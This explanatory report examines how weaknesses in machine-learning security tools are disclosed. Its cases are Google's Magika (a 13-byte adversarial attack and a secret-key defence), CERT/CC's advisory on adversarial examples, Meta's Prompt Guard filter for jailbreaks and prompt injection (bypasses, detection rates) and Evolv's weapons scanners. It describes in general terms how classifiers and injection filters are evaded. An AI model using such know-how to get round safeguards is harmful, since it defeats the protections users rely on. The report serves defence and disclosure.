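On 15 February 2024 Google released Magika, its file-identification model, for anyone to download. Google's *Magika* (2024) explains that the model directs files in Gmail, Google Drive and Safe Browsing to the right scanners, and that these services handle hundreds of billions of files a week. Compared with Google's earlier handwritten rules, Magika had improved the accuracy of file identification by 50% and allowed specialised scanners to examine 11% more files. But the release also told attackers that Gmail used the model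 and gave them a copy, so they could test attacks on it without sending any emails.

The weakness soon became public in general terms. On 27 July 2024 an outside user, lebr0nli (2024), posted a program that Magika confidently identified as an image. One of the developers replied that a newer version identified the file correctly and that they would work on making the model more resistant to attack, but that making it completely attack-proof was "likely an impossible task".

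*Magika* (2024), a research paper by Google's developers, gave a similar warning that September. It said that because the model was public, attackers might find small changes that made it misidentify a file. Doing this automatically without breaking the file "may be non-trivial", it said, but it gave no estimate of how often it would succeed. It also noted that attackers could fool rule-based tools, sometimes just by adding blank space, so the warning was a reason to add protections but not to go back to the old rules.

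### Thirteen bytes

A year later, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) measured the weakness. Yanick Fratantonio had announced Magika for Google in 2024. The researchers assumed the attacker had full access to the public model, which was then the same as the one in Gmail, and counted how many bytes the attacker had to change. Unlike the L2 norm, this count ignores the size of each change.

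The researchers tested seven common formats, including PDFs, Office documents and ZIP archives, and altered only parts of each file that they could change without breaking it. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90% of the files. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so 13 bytes are just under 1% of its input, though a far smaller share of most files.

The attack fooled Magika 90% of the time, but that is not the rate at which malware reached an inbox. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers tested the whole system by sending an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. This proves that the attack could work from end to end, but it was a single demonstration under favourable conditions. The researchers had picked a file that popular antivirus programs already missed. Getting around Gmail's other checks also made the PDF less likely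 to open normally for some recipients. An attacker sending ordinary malware to ordinary users would probably have succeeded much less often.

### A secret key for the production model

Nasr and colleagues didn't try to make Magika immune to adversarial examples, which researchers had failed to achieve for any model in over a decade. They wanted to make sure that practising on the public model no longer helped anyone attack Gmail. Several simpler defences disappointed them:

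- **Retraining the production model from a different random start.** With 10 changed bytes, an attack designed on one such model fooled another only 35% of the time. But an attacker could train several models, look for changes that fooled them all, and recover most of the lost success.
- **Reading a different selection of bytes.** Against this defence, an attacker who trained enough models got above 90% again.
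- **Adversarial training.** Training the model to resist 10 changed bytes reduced its accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training it to resist 15 reduced accuracy to below 90%. If the first loss carried over to Gmail, every hundred billion files would include two billion additional mistakes.

The researchers chose a defence that scrambles the bytes before the model reads them, using a secret key and a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more rounds. The production model learns to identify files in this scrambled form. An attacker without the key can only practise on models that see the bytes scrambled differently or left unscrambled, so a change that fools those models usually has a different effect on Gmail's. More rounds would hide the file's patterns from the model as well as the attacker. With one round, the model remained accurate,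 and the scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

The researchers then tested the defence against an attacker with enough computing power to train 512 substitute models. This attacker succeeded 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. Google's engineers helped deploy the defence in Gmail before the paper appeared.

The figures before and after the defence aren't directly comparable, because the attacker effectively had Gmail's own model at first but only imitations of it afterwards. Someone who stole the key and the production model could still attack it successfully. The researchers also acknowledged that an attacker may be willing to change far more than 50 bytes, and that one with a large budget could search for a bypass by sending many test files. Google's defence therefore reduces the weakness without eliminating it, but it is worthwhile because it removes most of the advantage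 that the public release had given attackers.

### What each side knew and when

Google clearly knew about the attack before the live test, because the Gmail team had approved it and several of the researchers worked for Google. But the paper doesn't give the date when the team first heard about the problem or when the defence went live. Outsiders can reconstruct the Cylance events almost day by day, but for Gmail they can only work out that the public model was useful for attacks from some time after February 2024 until some time before October 2025, a period of up to 20 months.

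| Date | Event | What customers could learn | What attackers could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2019 | Skylight's post | Cylance misses most malware altered in a certain way | That a bypass exists and how Skylight searched for it |
| 21 July 2019 | Cylance's announcement | An update is coming, and Cylance considers the problem limited | What kind of features Cylance has removed |
| 1 August 2019 | CERT/CC's note | Similar bypasses probably remain, so other protections are necessary | That the same approach may work on other products |
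| 7 September 2019 | Skylight's update | The home edition is still exposed | The complete bypass |
| 15 February 2024 | Google's release of Magika | A machine learning model directs Gmail's files to scanners | The model itself |
| 27 July 2024 | Public report by a user | Magika can be wrong about a working program | One example that fools the current version |
| September 2024 | Google's research paper | Small changes might fool the model | Little that the release hadn't already made clear |
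| Not public | Google learns of the attack and installs the defence | Nothing | Nothing |
| October 2025 | Nasr and colleagues' paper | How serious the weakness was and how Google responded | How the attack worked on a model that Gmail no longer uses |

In the Gmail case, ordinary users lost little by not being told until the defence was ready, because they can't patch Gmail or choose its scanners. Cylance's customers could choose to add a second scanner, and the post of 18 July gave them a reason to, but few companies can do that in three days. The CERT/CC note came after the patch but was probably more useful to them, because it gave them a reason to keep a second scanner.

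Coordination was also easier for Google. It could change one model on its own servers, whereas Cylance had to update software on its customers' computers. Some of the researchers also worked for Google. An outside firm like Skylight has to trust that the vendor will act on a private report. That is a reason to set a deadline for publication, but not to publish without warning the vendor.

Companies that use Magika in their own security systems are more like Cylance's customers. The defence in Gmail doesn't protect them, and the paper gives attackers a detailed account of how the public model fails. The researchers released the code for their defence but not the training data. A company that wants its own secret key has to collect millions of files and train a model on them, and training took Google about a week per attempt.

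Google has done little to tell these users. On 6 November 2025, a month after the paper, it released a new version that recognises more than 200 file types. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) mentions over a million downloads a month, but not the attack or the defence. The project's GitHub front page, Google's *Magika*, still advertises the model's role in protecting Gmail users. It also highlights that Magika stays fast by reading only a limited part of each file, a design choice that one of the developers named in 2024 as a reason why bypasses were possible. A disclaimer at the bottom of the page says Magika is not an official Google project and comes without any warranty.

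## A public advisory for a whole class of models

In its 2019 note on Cylance, the CERT Coordination Center warned that more bypasses probably remained because the product relied on a neural network. On 19 March 2020 it published vulnerability note VU#425163, by Jonathan Spring, Allen Householder and two colleagues, which extends the warning to every neural network trained by gradient descent, whoever sells it. The note lists no affected versions, patch or vendors, and its severity score is 0.

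### The claim in words and symbols

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, written together as θ. Given an input x, it produces an answer f(θ, x), and a loss function L measures how far that answer is from the correct label y. Ideally, training would find

θ* = the value of θ that minimises the expected loss, E[L(f(θ, x), y)].

Computing θ* is usually impractical. Developers instead use gradient descent, which reduces the loss step by step until it reaches a good enough substitute, θ̂. According to CERT/CC, an attacker can start from an input x that the finished network labels y and find an altered input x′ for which

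f(θ̂, x′) = y′, while the difference between x and x′ is smaller than ε.

Here y′ can be any other label, and ε is "some arbitrary" size. CERT/CC gives neither a norm nor a value for ε, although the truth of the claim depends on both. If "arbitrary" means "however small", the claim is wrong for most inputs. A network's scores normally change continuously with the input, so a small enough change can't alter a label that scores clearly higher than the others. If "arbitrary" means too small for a person to notice, the evidence for the claim is strong for ordinary image models but weaker for hardened ones. The best CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench still labels about 85% of images correctly under the standard L2 attacks.

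CERT/CC also states the claim in plain language, saying that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't limit how much the attacker can change the input. It also suits malware better, since attackers can add as much harmless material to a file as they like.

CERT/CC attributes the weakness to gradient descent and limits its note to models trained that way, although it acknowledges that other kinds of model can fail. Aghakhani and colleagues used added text and bytes to fool a random forest, which consists of decision trees and isn't trained by gradient descent. The malware detectors that Trellix describes also use decision trees, so a Trellix customer could read the note and wrongly conclude that the products are safe from such attacks.

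CERT/CC gives three examples of possible harm:

- An attacker who controls an audio clip can make speech recognition software transcribe it as any text they choose.
- Special glasses frames, or edits to a photograph, can make face recognition software mistake one person for another of the attacker's choice.
- In March 2019 researchers showed on a closed course that stickers on the road could make a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes. Others used projected images for a similar attack in January 2020.

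In the cases CERT/CC knew of, the attacker needed between seconds and weeks of computing time on ordinary hardware.

### Fields designed for patchable software

CERT/CC's notes follow a standard form, and several fields make little sense for this weakness. The "Solution" field normally names a patch, but here CERT/CC writes that it knows of no "specific practical solution." It recommends instead that developers use adversarial training and test their models with public attack tools, and that anyone who deploys a model surround it with other protections. CERT/CC considers these other protections especially important for security products, because those products are built to handle hostile inputs.

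CERT/CC cautions that adversarial training makes attacks harder but not impossible. It doesn't mention the loss of accuracy that Google's researchers later measured on Magika. CERT/CC also dismisses defences that only process the data first, because they fail once the attacker knows about them. The defence that Google later installed in Gmail is a partial exception, because it depends on a secret key.

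The vendor list is empty because CERT/CC considered the advisory generic and notified nobody. For an ordinary flaw, customers can use the list to see whose product to check and which company has to repair it. No company owns gradient descent, so none could be listed as responsible for repairing it. CERT/CC also couldn't have listed the companies that use it, since vendors rarely reveal their training methods.

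The form lists the date CERT/CC published the advisory as the date the weakness became public, but researchers had been publishing attacks on machine learning since at least 2004, according to Spring and colleagues.

The severity score of 0 is the most misleading entry. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10, and every component of this score is blank, so the 0 does not mean that CERT/CC judged the weakness harmless. Software that sorts notes by score would still put this one last.

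Spring and colleagues later worked out what CVSS score the weakness would get if somebody filled in the form. CVSS asks for the reasonable worst case, in which an attacker might reach the model over a network and automate the attack without a password or any action by the user. If the model steers a car, the attack could cause a crash. These answers give the maximum score of 10.0, even if the attacker learns nothing confidential. The researchers doubted that this score was sensible either and suspected that CVSS was unsuited to the task. The same weakness in an app that sorts holiday photographs would do almost no damage, so a severity score only makes sense for a particular use.

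### What a CVE identifier could refer to

The note has no CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues used the note for a thought experiment about what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE identifiers. The table compares three things an identifier could refer to. The first two rows are based on their paper, and the third describes current practice for ordinary software.

| What receives the number | Example | Who would assign it | What a user could do |
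|---|---|---|---|
| A training method | Gradient descent | A coordinator such as CERT/CC, since the method has no owner | Ask vendors whether they use it and add other protections |
| A trained model | A published model that detects people in video | The developer, if it has the authority, or a coordinator | Find products that contain the model and change how they use it |
| A product | A login system or chatbot | Usually the vendor | Install the fixed version |

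Spring and colleagues applied the CVE rules of the time to the training method one by one. Under those rules, a flaw should count as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy. They suggested that a maximum false negative rate could serve as such a policy, and that an attacker would violate it by sending inputs that are normally rare. The rules also required a single CVE identifier for a specification that nobody can use securely. MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files, was a precedent, since it received an identifier after researchers found it insecure. They concluded that the note deserved an identifier under a literal reading of the rules.

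Several CERT/CC analysts still preferred to treat the weakness as a category of flaw. They pointed out that attackers have less control over the input to some models than to others. They also pointed out that many organisations require staff to fix every flaw with a CVE identifier promptly, which staff can't do if the only known remedy is to add other protections.

The CVE Program's 2026 rules leave the question open. They still require a single number when no secure use exists, and numbering organisations are to assign one if they can't reach a clear decision. But every entry must identify at least one affected product by details such as supplier and version. Gradient descent has no supplier or version, and naming every product that uses it would be impossible.

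Giving individual trained models their own identifiers would make the advice more specific. Spring and colleagues give the example of a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two well-known models for detecting people. An operator who knew about this failure could switch to infrared cameras, because a pattern that fools them is harder to make, or require everyone on the site to wear a uniform. A warning about gradient descent is too general to suggest either measure.

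The disadvantage is the number of entries. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred a year, a small addition to the 48,171 entries in 2025. Their estimate now looks too low, since Liang and colleagues found more than 32,000 model cards on a single site in 2024. If susceptibility to adversarial examples is enough for an entry, nearly every released model would need one that stays open indefinitely. Spring and colleagues also worried that developers would see an entry as a black mark and stop sharing their models.

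NVIDIA would assign the CVE identifier to the application instead. It compares adversarial inputs to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field such as a website's search box. The database works as designed, and the website is at fault for passing the commands on. The comparison is only partly convincing, because web developers know how to keep user input separate from database commands, while nobody has a reliable way to filter out all adversarial inputs. With the identifier on the application, security teams would know where to act but would still lack a complete fix.

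### Why software procedures fit poorly

Two reports by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain why the usual procedures work badly for such flaws. In *Securing AI*, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) illustrate the drawbacks of a "patch" with the winning entry in a competition to harden an image classifier. The entry required training on more than a billion extra images and reduced accuracy from 79% to 62%, and attackers could still fool the classifier more than half the time. OpenAI noticed an error in the training data of its language model GPT-3 but decided that it didn't justify retraining the model, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

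Lohn and Hoffman conclude that customers will have to make more of the security decisions, and that disclosures should therefore inform both customers and vendors. Some existing policies conflict with this. The British government, for instance, doesn't disclose vulnerabilities in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw would bring no security benefit. Applied to machine learning, that policy could keep customers from learning which products they most need to protect in other ways.

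They also recommend publishing working attacks more often. A vendor may adapt a model to each customer, so a security team can't tell from the version number whether its own copy is vulnerable and has to try the attack. They consider publishing attacks on models less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software because attacks on models tend to be unreliable. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to fool a model may fail when the light changes. That argument is much weaker for malware detectors, because a file is the same on every computer and Skylight's bypass worked on most of the malware Skylight tried.

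The 2023 report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* summarises a workshop that CSET and Stanford University held in July 2022. It notes that a weakness can disappear or change when a company retrains its model on new data, so a published finding may soon be out of date. It also describes deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be attacking the system or may just be outdoors on a sunny day.

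Because of these difficulties, a company that learns of a weakness may not know whether it is reportable, whom to tell or whether another company's version has it too. Spring and colleagues add that academics and security staff lack a common vocabulary, and that vendors may regard their choice of algorithm as a trade secret. The workshop participants recommended information-sharing arrangements between organisations that deploy AI, but mostly avoided proposing sweeping legal changes. They noted that most known attacks had taken place in research settings.

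The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they share contributors. Spring co-wrote the CERT/CC note, the thought experiment and the workshop report, and gave feedback on the CSET brief. Lohn co-wrote the brief and the workshop report.

### The catalogues in 2025 and 2026

Since then, the CVE Program has moved towards assigning identifiers to flaws in products. By October 2025, its AI working group had drafted a guide for companies that release products with AI, according to CVE Board minutes. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Keller reports in *No CVE, no problem?* that one of the group's early conclusions was that it would generally not give a CVE identifier to an injection that only gets past a detector, but might give one to an injection that exposes personal data. Keller works for a security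 vendor, but this account fits the CVE rules on imperfect detection. By this logic, a new way around one of NVIDIA's prompt filters wouldn't normally get an identifier.

A vulnerability number can work well for a flaw in a specific product. For example, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists a prompt injection flaw in software from GitLab that let attackers read private material, along with the affected versions. Customers can check whether their version is affected and update, though the language model inside may still be open to other injections.

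Categories are less reliable. Cisco filed a 2023 flaw in its Snort network scanner under the category for adversarial inputs to recognition systems. But the entry in GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* describes a fault in the handling of file transfers and doesn't mention machine learning. A count of the entries in this category will therefore give the wrong figure for how often vendors disclose such weaknesses.

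In 2026 much of the CVE Program's work on AI concerned flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, rather than weaknesses in models. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a pilot scheme that lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to some of the flaws their models discover. A forum in July drew more than 700 registrations and dealt mainly with the growing volume of reports, including duplicates and false alarms. The CVE Program (2026) recorded no clear consensus on how much it should change.

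Separate databases for AI flaws, such as the AI Vulnerability Database, which has 40 entries, haven't filled the gap. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with an AI safety arm, can now assign CVE identifiers, but TechInformed's *CSA pulls AI agents into cyber controls* reports that the alliance will start with flaws in its own software tools.

### A vulnerability for two weeks

A March 2026 case involving antivirus software, though not machine learning specifically, shows that experts still disagree about when a failure to detect malware counts as a vulnerability. The researcher Christopher Aziz had found that scanners could miss malware in a ZIP archive whose header misstated how the contents were compressed. Only one of 51 antivirus engines detected the malware in Aziz's test, according to SC Media.

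CERT/CC notified nearly all the affected vendors on 12 January and published a note on 9 March. The public CVE entry, preserved on Tenable's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026) page, left open whether ordinary extraction tools would reveal the hidden malware. On 11 March, *Analyzing "Zombie Zip" Files (CVE-2026-0866)* (Stevens, 2026) called the problem a new vulnerability but said that ZIP utilities couldn't open such a file. An attacker would need a special program to unpack it.

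CERT/CC rejected the CVE identifier on 18 March, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026) record shows, and retracted the note on 24 March. It explains in *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) that it had mistakenly believed standard tools could extract the malware. It now considers this a way to hide malware and says the technique doesn't "meaningfully violate" a security boundary.

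The retraction is defensible, because an attacker who can already run a special unpacking program on the victim's computer has got past an important defence. In 2004 CERT/CC published a note on a similar trick, *Anti-virus software may not properly scan malformed zip archives*, and never retracted it. CERT/CC distinguishes the two cases because the retracted one requires special unpacking tools.

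But this reasoning is hard to apply consistently. A packed program also hides its code from scanners and includes its own unpacking routine, and customers reasonably expect a malware detector to cope with at least the common packers. Cisco confirmed that its ClamAV scanner couldn't read the malformed archives but called this a "hardening suggestion" rather than a vulnerability, though the failure affects customers the same way whatever it is called.

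The retracted note also shows that a full vendor list can be of little use. CERT/CC named 29 vendors, but only Cisco had supplied a statement, so customers of the other 28 learned nothing about their own product from the list. CERT/CC still advises vendors to warn users about malformed archives, but security teams that work from CVE identifiers are now less likely to see the advice.

### Whether so general a warning helps

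Critics can reasonably object that VU#425163 doesn't help anyone act. A security team can't search its computers for gradient descent, and if it finds a product that uses the method, it has no fix to install. NVIDIA's objection to CVE identifiers for models is similar. Security staff could also start to ignore such warnings if they received many of them.

The case for the note is that, since March 2020, vendors have had no good excuse for treating this weakness as a surprise, and buyers have been able to cite a recognised security body when asking about it. Spring and colleagues hoped that numbering such flaws would at least make organisations reconsider whether they needed the affected systems and had protected them well enough.

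The warning is therefore most useful to a company that is still choosing a malware detector. The company can ask what kind of model the product contains, how the vendor tested it against attack and what else would stop malware that the model misses, and choose another product if the answers are poor. A company that already owns the detector has fewer options. The best is to add a second kind of protection, which was already in the Cylance note.

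## Meta's Prompt Guard: a filter published with a warning

CERT/CC's advisory on gradient descent named no products, so buyers had to work out for themselves where it applied. Meta published a similar warning about its own product, Prompt Guard, a filter for attacks on language models. When it released the filter in July 2024, Meta wrote on the model card that attackers could use the public copy to prepare ways around it.

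### What the filter does

An application built on a language model usually combines the developer's instructions with text from users, websites or emails, and the model can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't. A user may type a jailbreak, or a stranger may plant a prompt injection on a web page that the model will process. Prompt Guard is a classifier that checks text for both kinds of attack before it reaches the language model. It has about 280 million parameters, which makes it small enough to run without specialised hardware, and it processes up to 512 tokens at a time. It is open-weight, so developers can download it and run it on their own computers.

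The first version sorted text into three categories. "Jailbreak" meant an explicit attempt to override the language model's instructions. "Injection" meant any out-of-place instruction, such as a request on a web page to recommend one product over all others. Everything else was "benign". Meta suggested that developers block only jailbreaks in what users typed, but both kinds of attack in text from third parties, since there is little reason for instructions to appear there.

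### The warning and the first bypass

In the first card, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, Meta wrote that the filter is "not immune to adaptive attacks" because the model was public and attackers could use known methods to construct text it would misclassify. Meta also warned that a single model can't catch every application's attacks, since the same prompt may be harmless in one product and malicious in another.

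Meta still considered the filter worth using. It argued that less motivated attackers use common phrases that are easy to detect, and that an attacker has to fool both the filter and the language model. Its test results fit the first argument. The filter caught 99.9% of jailbreaks from the same collections as its training data and flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. On a separate collection, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.9% of harmless prompts. It did worst on difficult injections hidden in documents, catching 71.4%. Meta reported no test in which an attacker adapted the text to get past the released model.

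Aman Priyanshu of the security firm Robust Intelligence defeated the filter with a trivial change to the text within days of its release, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*. The OECD's incident monitor recorded the finding as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

Meta's warning was accurate, but it gave customers a poor idea of how much skill an attacker needed. A developer who read about "adversarial attack recipes" might reasonably have accepted some risk from experts while relying on the filter to stop amateurs. The result of even one attempt by Meta's staff to evade the filter would have been more useful.

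### The second version

Meta released version 2 in April 2025. Meta reports in its model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, that it changed how the model processes text before classifying it, to resist attacks aimed at that step. It also enlarged the training data, changed the training method to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text, and added a smaller, faster model.

Meta compared the versions on a private collection of English prompts that it hadn't used in training. It set each model's threshold so that the model flagged 1% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, version 1 caught 21.2% of the jailbreaks and version 2 caught 97.5%.

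The first figure is surprisingly low for a model whose card lists 97.5% on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The test prompts differ, but the difference in false positive rates probably explains much of the gap, because the earlier result came with false alarms on 3.9% of harmless prompts. Meta suggested on the first card that developers who found a rate of 3–5% too high could raise the threshold. If their prompts resembled those in the later test, doing so would have removed most of their protection.

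Meta also tested both versions on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and calendars. The attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns. With the threshold set so that false alarms reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by 3%, version 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks and version 1 prevented 67.6%. The best competing filter in Meta's comparison prevented 22.2%.

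The new version has only two categories, "benign" and "malicious". Meta dropped the "injection" label because it had found the objective "too broad to be useful". *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), Meta's paper on the security toolkit that includes the filter, explains that the label caused too many false alarms when the model had no information about what the user wanted. Version 2 therefore looks only for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so it is no longer meant to catch the planted request to recommend a product.

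Meta still lists adaptive attacks as a limitation, along with application-specific attacks and the smaller model's worse performance in languages other than English. But its warning about adaptive attacks is weaker than in 2024. It now says that attackers may develop "sophisticated attacks", although the attack on version 1 was not sophisticated, and it no longer mentions that the public release helps attackers.

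### Known attacks and adaptive attacks

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) provides an independent check on Meta's figures. It compared fifteen filters on text that agents' tools return, again with thresholds that flag 1% of harmless text. The table combines Liu's results with Meta's for the larger version 2 model.

| Test | Attacks in the test | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
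| Meta, private English prompts | Jailbreaks from collections not used in training | 21.2% | 97.5% |
| Meta, AgentDojo, 3% fewer successful tasks | One fixed template | 67.6% | 81.2% |
| Liu, AgentDojo | Three fixed templates | 9.5% | 69.4% |
| Liu, AgentDojo | Five other fixed templates | 1.5% | 78.8% |
| Liu, τ-bench (customer service) | Fixed instructions in product names | 2.9% | 57.9% |
| Liu, BIPIA (emails, tables and code) | Fixed instructions with varied goals | 36.0% | 10.4% |

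None of these figures measures an adaptive attack. For AgentDojo, Chennabasappa and colleagues ran the filter over recordings of ten language models that had already faced the attack, so the attacker could not adapt to the filter. Liu also used only ready-made attacks and therefore describes the detection rates as upper bounds. Meta attributes the rise to 97.5% to a training method that gives the highest scores to prompts similar to known attacks. A high score on such a test is good evidence that the filter will stop people who copy a well-known jailbreak, but little evidence that it will stop someone who downloads the filter and rewrites a prompt until it passes.

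Only one of Meta's improvements, the change to text processing, was aimed at a way of evading the filter. Meta does not report detection rates for such attacks before and after the change, so developers have to trust that it works or test it themselves.

Liu's results support Meta's decision to drop the "injection" label, but they also show that dropping it may have made the filter miss more attacks. When Liu used version 1 with both attack labels, as Meta had recommended for third-party text, it flagged 31.9% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo at its default threshold. If each flag stopped the task, 53.6% of tasks would have failed, compared with 2.1% for version 2. On BIPIA, however, version 1 caught more than three times as many attacks as version 2. Many of BIPIA's attacks are requests for something unwanted, such as an answer in a different format, and version 2's narrower definition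 probably excludes some of them.

### The access form and the licence

Meta requires users to identify themselves before downloading either version from its Hugging Face page. The form for version 1 asks for a name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title. The form for version 2 asks for a full legal name and the organisation's full name "with all corporate identifiers". The forms may discourage casual misuse, and they give Meta a list of people it could contact about a weakness. They don't keep the model from attackers, because the licence allows anyone who has the files to redistribute them. Another user, Niansuh, has already uploaded a copy of version 1 as *Prompt-Guard-86M* under the same licence.

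Version 1's licence includes the acceptable use policy for Meta's Llama 3.1 language models. The policy bans uses such as fraud, spam and weapons development, which are more relevant to a model that writes text than to a filter. Read literally, it also bans use in operating critical infrastructure, so an electricity company couldn't use the filter to protect an AI assistant in its control room. Meta doesn't connect this ban to any weakness of the filter.

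One clause requires developers to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their AI systems. A company that relies on Prompt Guard arguably has to tell its customers that attackers can evade it, but Meta doesn't say what counts as appropriate disclosure.

Meta supplies the model "as is" under both licences and makes the user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using it. Like NVIDIA's wording, this shifts responsibility to the user, but Meta hasn't published the adaptive tests the user needs to judge whether the model is appropriate.

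Meta's advice to use the filter as one layer among several is the most helpful of its terms. Chennabasappa and colleagues measured what a second layer adds. In their AgentDojo recordings, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no filter and 7.5% with version 2. The rate fell to 1.75% when they added AlignmentCheck, a large language model that checks whether the agent's actions still match the user's request. The agent completed 47.7% of tasks with no protection, 47.0% with the filter and 42.7% with both. Developers can use these figures to decide whether the extra protection is worth the lost tasks, at least against the attack in the recordings.

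### Why version 1 still has millions of downloads

Developers who use Prompt Guard have to replace the model themselves to get version 2, whereas Gmail's users got Google's defence automatically. *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, on Meta's developer site, tells developers to switch and calls the new version a "drop-in replacement" for all uses. That is too strong, because developers who relied on the "injection" label lose it, as Meta notes further down the page. Software that expects three categories also needs changes.

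In September 2026, a Hugging Face record listed 4,494,080 downloads for version 1, which Meta had replaced 17 months earlier. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, this number covers the previous 30 days, an average of about 150,000 downloads a day.

The number of people or companies behind these downloads is certainly much smaller. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for a particular file, normally a small configuration file, counts as a download, even if the software only checks the file and never fetches the model. Repeat downloads by the same user also count, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. A server that restarted every ten minutes and contacted the site each time would add 4,320 downloads a month, so about 1,040 such servers could account for the total.

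Researchers who study the site agree that automation distorts its figures. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that automated software tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the totals, particularly for small models, and Prompt Guard is small. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cautions that the counts mix people's downloads with calls from scripts. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, attribute the high raw counts of models from before 2023 to outdated software that keeps loading them without meaningful use, so they count only downloads in a model's first year. Their rule would exclude all 4.5 million downloads, but it is a general assumption about old models, not a measurement of this one.

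The growth in downloads also suggests automation. On 3 June 2026, version 1's page showed 897,744 downloads for the previous month, and the monthly figure had risen fivefold by September. Over the same period, the model's "likes", which Hugging Face doesn't let scripts add, rose from 333 to 399. New likes arrived only slightly faster than before, so the number of interested developers probably didn't increase fivefold. A few large automated systems are a more plausible cause.

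Automated downloads can still represent real use. A company's server may fetch the filter whenever it starts and then check thousands of messages with it, which matters more than a single download by someone trying out the model. The public figures don't distinguish such a server from a test script that loads the model and does nothing, so nobody outside Meta and Hugging Face can say what share of the 4.5 million downloads came from systems that still depend on version 1.

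Some developers have moved to version 2. The documentation for a Mozilla.ai toolkit, *prompt guard*, lists only the version 2 models as supported. But on the same day in June, the larger version 2 model had 147,935 monthly downloads, about a sixth of version 1's. Automation probably inflates the older model's count more, since old software keeps requesting it, yet the gap is so large that migration was probably far from complete.

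The download figures are even weaker evidence on whether users followed the original warning, because a developer can keep version 1 and add other protections. Meta also recommended training the filter further on each application's own prompts. Hugging Face listed only five public models fine-tuned from version 1, though companies would normally keep theirs private.

Meta could do more to reach people who still use version 1. In June 2026 its card for version 1 mentioned neither the 2024 bypass nor the newer version, so a developer who found that page first had no reason to look for a replacement. Hugging Face sells publishers detailed access logs with anonymised user identifiers, which would let Meta estimate how many separate users remain. Because access to version 1 requires manual approval, Meta could direct new applicants to version 2.

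## Evolv's weapons scanners: limits that buyers were not told

Evolv Technology, a Massachusetts company that sells walk-through weapons scanners, advertised that they would detect all weapons while withholding from the public a test report in which they missed many knives. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company over its marketing and settled the case at the same time.

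### What the scanner senses

People walk through the Evolv Express scanner at a normal pace without emptying their pockets. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Software then classifies each object as a threat or a harmless item such as a phone. When it flags an object as a threat, a tablet shows a guard where on the body to search.

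Customers set the scanner's sensitivity, which works like the alarm threshold of a malware detector. At a higher setting, the scanner finds more weapons but also flags more laptops. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* quotes the FTC's view that detection "largely depends on the sensitivity level set by the user". Evolv had marketed the scanner as a way to avoid this trade-off.

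False alarm rates vary widely between sites. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city* reports that about 30% of the 14,000 morning entries at 27 Baltimore high schools trigger alerts, or roughly 155 per school. Cera and Koppelman obtained figures for *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action As Weapons Detection Company* showing that 23% of 145,460 scans in Dorchester County, Maryland, raised an alarm, and only one alarm in 272 led to a weapon. The digital rights group EFF reports 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, or about 4%, during a trial in the New York subway. The scanners' settings may have differed, and students carry more laptops and binders than most passengers.

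None of these sites can count the weapons that the scanner missed, because guards don't search people who pass without an alarm. Baltimore's scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. School staff credit deterrence, but the figures would be the same if students were carrying knives that the scanners didn't detect.

It's also unclear how much of the weakness lies in the machine learning model. The FTC's complaint, as quoted by EFF, called the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanner detects only metal and harmless metal objects can set it off. No model can recognise an object that the sensor doesn't register. But if the sensor registers a steel knife and the scanner doesn't alert, the cause could be the model or the chosen sensitivity. A software update might correct the model's errors,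 but not the sensor's limits.

### What the FTC alleged

According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, work faster and more accurately than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70%. The company had scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states, and schools made up about half of its business.

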